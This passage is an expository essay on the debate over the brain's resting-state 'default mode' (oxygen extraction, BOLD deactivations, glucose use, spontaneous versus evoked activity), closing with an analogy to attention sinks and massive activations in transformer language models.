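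The finding of no activation is less secure than it sounds. In a region of the right prefrontal cortex, the OEF was 11% below the mean in the first group (p = 0.004) and 13% below it in the second (p = 0.02). With 13 regions, the threshold for significance was about 0.0038, which the first result narrowly missed. Combining the two p-values by Fisher's method gives about 0.0008, which is below that threshold. Raichle and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between the two groups' regional OEF values, which would be surprising if the differences between regions were only noise.

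They argued that their measurements, with confidence limits of ±3%, would have revealed any substantial activation. But a mental task may change the OEF by no more than that. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people during a calculation task. Where the BOLD signal rose, blood flow increased by an average of 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, which together lower the OEF by only about 3%.

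The method is also better at detecting brief activation than sustained activation. Raichle and Snyder note that when a region stays activated, its OEF gradually returns towards its earlier level. If people daydream throughout a scan, the regions involved could look as if they were at baseline. The OEF results count against large, brief activations at rest, but not against continuous mental activity.

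Later measurements also qualify the claim that the OEF is uniform. Ito, Ibaraki and colleagues (2023), in *Oxygen extraction fraction is not uniform in human brain*, found values from 0.28 in the pons, part of the brainstem, to 0.44 in the outer occipital cortex. They studied only nine young men. Five of the seven cortical regions they measured fell between 0.38 and 0.40, so the OEF is roughly uniform across much of the cortex. Still, a region's OEF can differ from the mean for lasting reasons unrelated to activation.

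### Thinking at rest

The referee's suspicion was reasonable, because people left alone in a scanner do think. In *Conceptual Processing during the Conscious Resting State*, Binder, Frost and colleagues (1999) first checked this with 14 volunteers outside the main experiment. The volunteers reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 63% of their answers after rest, compared with 11% after a task in which they listened for patterns of high and low tones.

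Binder and colleagues then used fMRI to scan 30 people at rest, during the tone task and during a semantic task. In the semantic task, people heard the names of animals and responded to those that both live in the United States and are used by humans, such as the cow. If resting people retrieve and use knowledge, the tone task should interrupt this, but the semantic task should engage the same regions as rest.

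The results mostly matched this prediction. Several regions were more active at rest than during the tone task, including the posterior cingulate and parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, mainly on the left. Of these, only the right posterior cingulate was also more active at rest than during the semantic task. The lack of other differences is weak evidence by itself, because Binder and colleagues used a very strict significance threshold.

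A comparison that excluded rest gives stronger support. Binder and colleagues subtracted brain activity while people listened for particular consonants from activity during the semantic task. This revealed four of the same regions on the left, with centres only 4 to 9 millimetres from those found by comparing rest with the tone task. However, the semantic task did not activate one region low in the frontal lobe that was more active at rest than during the tone task.

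Because people used the same regions in both conditions, a "deactivation" can depend on which task researchers choose, though the overlap doesn't prove that people were doing the same thing in both. The overlap is also compatible with the OEF results, because continuous semantic processing need not lower the OEF.

### Whether rest has a special status

Morcom and Fletcher (2007), in *Does the brain have a baseline?*, argued that observations made at rest have no privileged status in explaining how the brain works. They divided the case for a default mode into three claims and questioned each, in passages that Neurocritic's *RESISTING A RESTing State* (2007) quotes at length. Raichle and Snyder replied in the same issue of *NeuroImage*.

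The first claim is that rest is an absolute baseline to which researchers should compare every other state. Morcom and Fletcher found the oxygen balance at rest interesting but irrelevant to how neural activity supports thought. Raichle and Snyder answered that their baseline is physiological rather than behavioural, and that it applies to PET but not directly to fMRI. They added that blood supply and metabolic demand are finely balanced throughout the brain at all times. Their reply defends the measurement but removes one of the main reasons to treat rest as special, because blood supply can match demand while a person is thinking.

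The second claim is that resting activity must be important because it uses so much energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses nearly 20% of its oxygen. Raichle and Snyder cite estimates that communication among neurons uses 60% to 80% of the brain's energy, and that responding to the environment may add as little as 0.5% to 1%. Morcom and Fletcher accepted that the resting brain is active but denied that its energy use shows what the activity is for. They seem right. This energy use is a good reason to study resting activity, but it would be the same whether the activity served planning, memory storage or readiness for the next stimulus.

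The third claim is that the same regions are consistently more active at rest. Morcom and Fletcher called the evidence inconclusive and questioned what would follow even if it was sound. Raichle and Snyder could point to later analyses by two other groups that had found the same pattern. But Morcom and Fletcher had a good argument about what would follow from it. They noted that Gusnard and Raichle had proposed functions for the posterior cingulate and precuneus by relying on tasks that increase activity there, such as judging space or processing emotion, so even supporters of the default mode had needed tasks to work out what rest involves.

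Raichle and Snyder's best evidence that resting activity is more than daydreaming comes from anaesthesia. The BOLD signal fluctuates slowly at rest, and regions that belong to the same brain system rise and fall together. This continues under general anaesthesia, when people presumably aren't daydreaming. *Unrest at rest* (2007), a companion article, suggests that such activity may help to consolidate past experience. However, coordinated fluctuations differ from a high average level of activity, so they don't explain why that level falls during tasks.

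By the end of their reply, Raichle and Snyder were defending a broader claim than the original one. They wrote that all parts of the brain have a default mode, and that the important distinction is between intrinsic activity, which is not a response to identifiable events, and evoked activity, which is. They regarded rest, like sleep and anaesthesia, as only one way to observe intrinsic activity. Morcom and Fletcher could accept this and still maintain that rest is just another mental state.

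### Whether the regions become less active

Recent measurements cast doubt on both sides' assumption that decreases in the BOLD signal during tasks reflect reduced activity. Epp and colleagues compared a calculation task with a simpler control task and found that oxygen use rose in 66% of the small volumes where the BOLD signal fell. The share was similar within the default mode network.

The BOLD signal can fall while tissue uses more oxygen, because the signal depends on the balance between oxygen supply and demand. If blood flow rises by 1% and oxygen use by 3%, the oxygen extraction fraction (OEF) rises by about 2% and the BOLD signal falls. Under the 2001 definition, this would be a deactivation.

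Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for glucose in *Task-evoked deactivations*. The team, which included Raichle and Snyder, scanned 22 older adults at rest and while they thought of words that began with three given letters. Estimated glucose use was higher during the word task in all 248 regions, and clearly higher in 45 of them. It rose in the posterior cingulate even though the BOLD signal fell there.

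Some decreases reappeared when Blazey and colleagues divided each region's value by the whole-brain average. If glucose use rises by 8% in the whole brain and by 3% in one region, that region's relative value falls by 4.6%, so a normalised map would show a decrease where glucose use had gone up.

These findings are not conclusive. Blazey and colleagues scanned rest and tasks on different days, so greater alertness on task days may have raised glucose use everywhere. They also could not rule out decreases of about 5% in some regions, and they cite studies by Hahn and colleagues in which glucose use in the default mode network fell during a version of Tetris but rose during a memory task. The fall in the BOLD signal during tasks is well established, but it no longer seems safe to infer from it that the default mode network shuts down.

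### Whether spontaneous and evoked activity add up

Raichle and Snyder's distinction between intrinsic and evoked activity raises another question, which is whether the two can be separated by subtraction. In the simplest model, the recorded signal is the sum of ongoing activity $X$ and an evoked response $Y$, and the two are independent. In lecture slides, Biyu He (2015), in *Computational modeling and fMRI*, explains how to test this with the variance of a sum:

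$$\sigma^2_{X+Y} = \sigma^2_X + \sigma^2_Y + 2r\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. If $r$ is zero or positive, the signal must vary at least as much after a stimulus as before it. It can vary less only if $r$ is below $-\sigma_Y/(2\sigma_X)$.

Biyu He applied this test in 2013 to people who were watching for a visual target. Mastrovito (2013) reviews the results in *Interactions between Resting-State and Task-Evoked Brain Activity Suggest a Different Approach*. Variability from trial to trial fell during the task in all 33 regions of interest, and the reduction was significant in 19. In a whole-brain analysis, variability fell in 86.8% of the volumes. Simulations suggested that the way blood flow responds to neural activity could not have caused the reduction.

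A simple example shows what a negative correlation would mean for subtraction. Suppose the response to a stimulus is $3 - 0.5X$, where $X$ is the ongoing activity and averages zero. When $X$ is −4, the response is 5 and the total is 1. When $X$ is 4, the response is 1 and the total is 5. The stimulus has halved the difference in activity between the two cases, from 8 to 4. Averaging over many trials gives a response of 3, which is the correct average but hides how much the response depended on the brain's prior state.

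The test assumes that ongoing activity varies as much after the stimulus as before. If the stimulus reduces the standard deviation of $X$ from 4 to 3, and $Y$ has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of $X$, the total variance falls from 16 to 10 even though $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated. Biyu He states this assumption but prefers an account in which the division into ongoing and evoked activity is artificial, so there are no separate signals to correlate. In this account, the brain's activity follows a single path through its possible states, and the path narrows during a task.

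Other studies have found that ongoing activity and the evoked response simply add together. *Coherent spontaneous activity accounts for trial-to-trial variability in human evoked brain responses* (2006) reports this in human fMRI. Biyu He suggests that such results can arise because ongoing activity changes slowly and is much larger than the evoked response, so the signal just after a stimulus closely resembles the signal just before it. *Beyond the evoked/intrinsic neural process dichotomy*, a review of both kinds of evidence, concludes that simple addition is false or at least not universal.

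The energy estimates compare the brain's total energy use with and without a task, so they don't depend on whether ongoing activity and task activity interact. But if the two do interact, a small increase in total energy use doesn't mean that the task leaves the rest of the brain's activity unchanged.

### Comparing rest with attention sinks

None of these imaging studies covers artificial networks, so any comparison with attention sinks and massive activations is an analogy, but the histories are similar. For years, fMRI researchers averaged away slow fluctuations in the BOLD signal as noise, and only later studied them for their own sake. Bondarenko and colleagues examined extreme activations in transformers because they made models hard to compress, and Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" after their models broke when they discarded old tokens. Other researchers then began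 to study what function both phenomena served.

In both fields, a large quantity need not play an equally large role in a task. Researchers can't infer what resting activity does from the brain's energy budget, or what the first token contributes to the output of Llama 3.1 8B from that token's 70% share of attention.

Relative measures can also mislead in both fields. In the earlier softmax example, the sink's attention weight fell only because another token's score rose. Similarly, a region's normalised glucose use can fall because glucose use in the rest of the brain has risen more.

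Looking for conditions that change the default activity also helps. Binder and colleagues learned more about rest by adding a semantic task than they could have by scanning people only at rest. Guo and colleagues identified a dormant head in Llama 2 by comparing its behaviour on Wikipedia articles and computer code.

The analogy does not extend to what researchers can measure. When they run the same text through a network twice, they get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The network has no ongoing activity from before the text, so Biyu He's question about how such activity combines with the response doesn't arise. Researchers can also record every activation, whereas an fMRI signal reflects blood oxygen in a volume containing many neurons.

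A neural network also has a true zero, although zero is often a poor value to use for ablation. Researchers can tell from a single run whether a head adds nothing, so they never have the referee's problem of deciding which of two conditions changed. The BOLD signal has no true zero, and the mean OEF is a baseline only by definition.

An attention sink also has no known counterpart to mind-wandering. A resting person's thoughts change even when what they see and hear stays the same, whereas the activations at a sink can change only if the text does. A transformer has no resting state either, since it computes nothing until it receives an input.

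Massive activations more closely resemble one proposed function of intrinsic activity. Raichle and Snyder suggest that a constant balance of excitation and inhibition may set how strongly neurons respond to new input. A massive activation also affects the strength of other signals, because normalisation shrinks the rest of the token's vector. But the mechanisms have little in common. The brain's balance involves continuous input to neurons throughout the cortex, whereas a massive activation is a nearly fixed number at one or a few tokens.

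An attention head may attend to a sink until a trigger appears, much as the default mode network is more active until a demanding task begins. But when the sink is a no-op, strong attention to it means the head is adding almost nothing, whereas the default mode network uses a lot of energy at rest and may be processing meaning.
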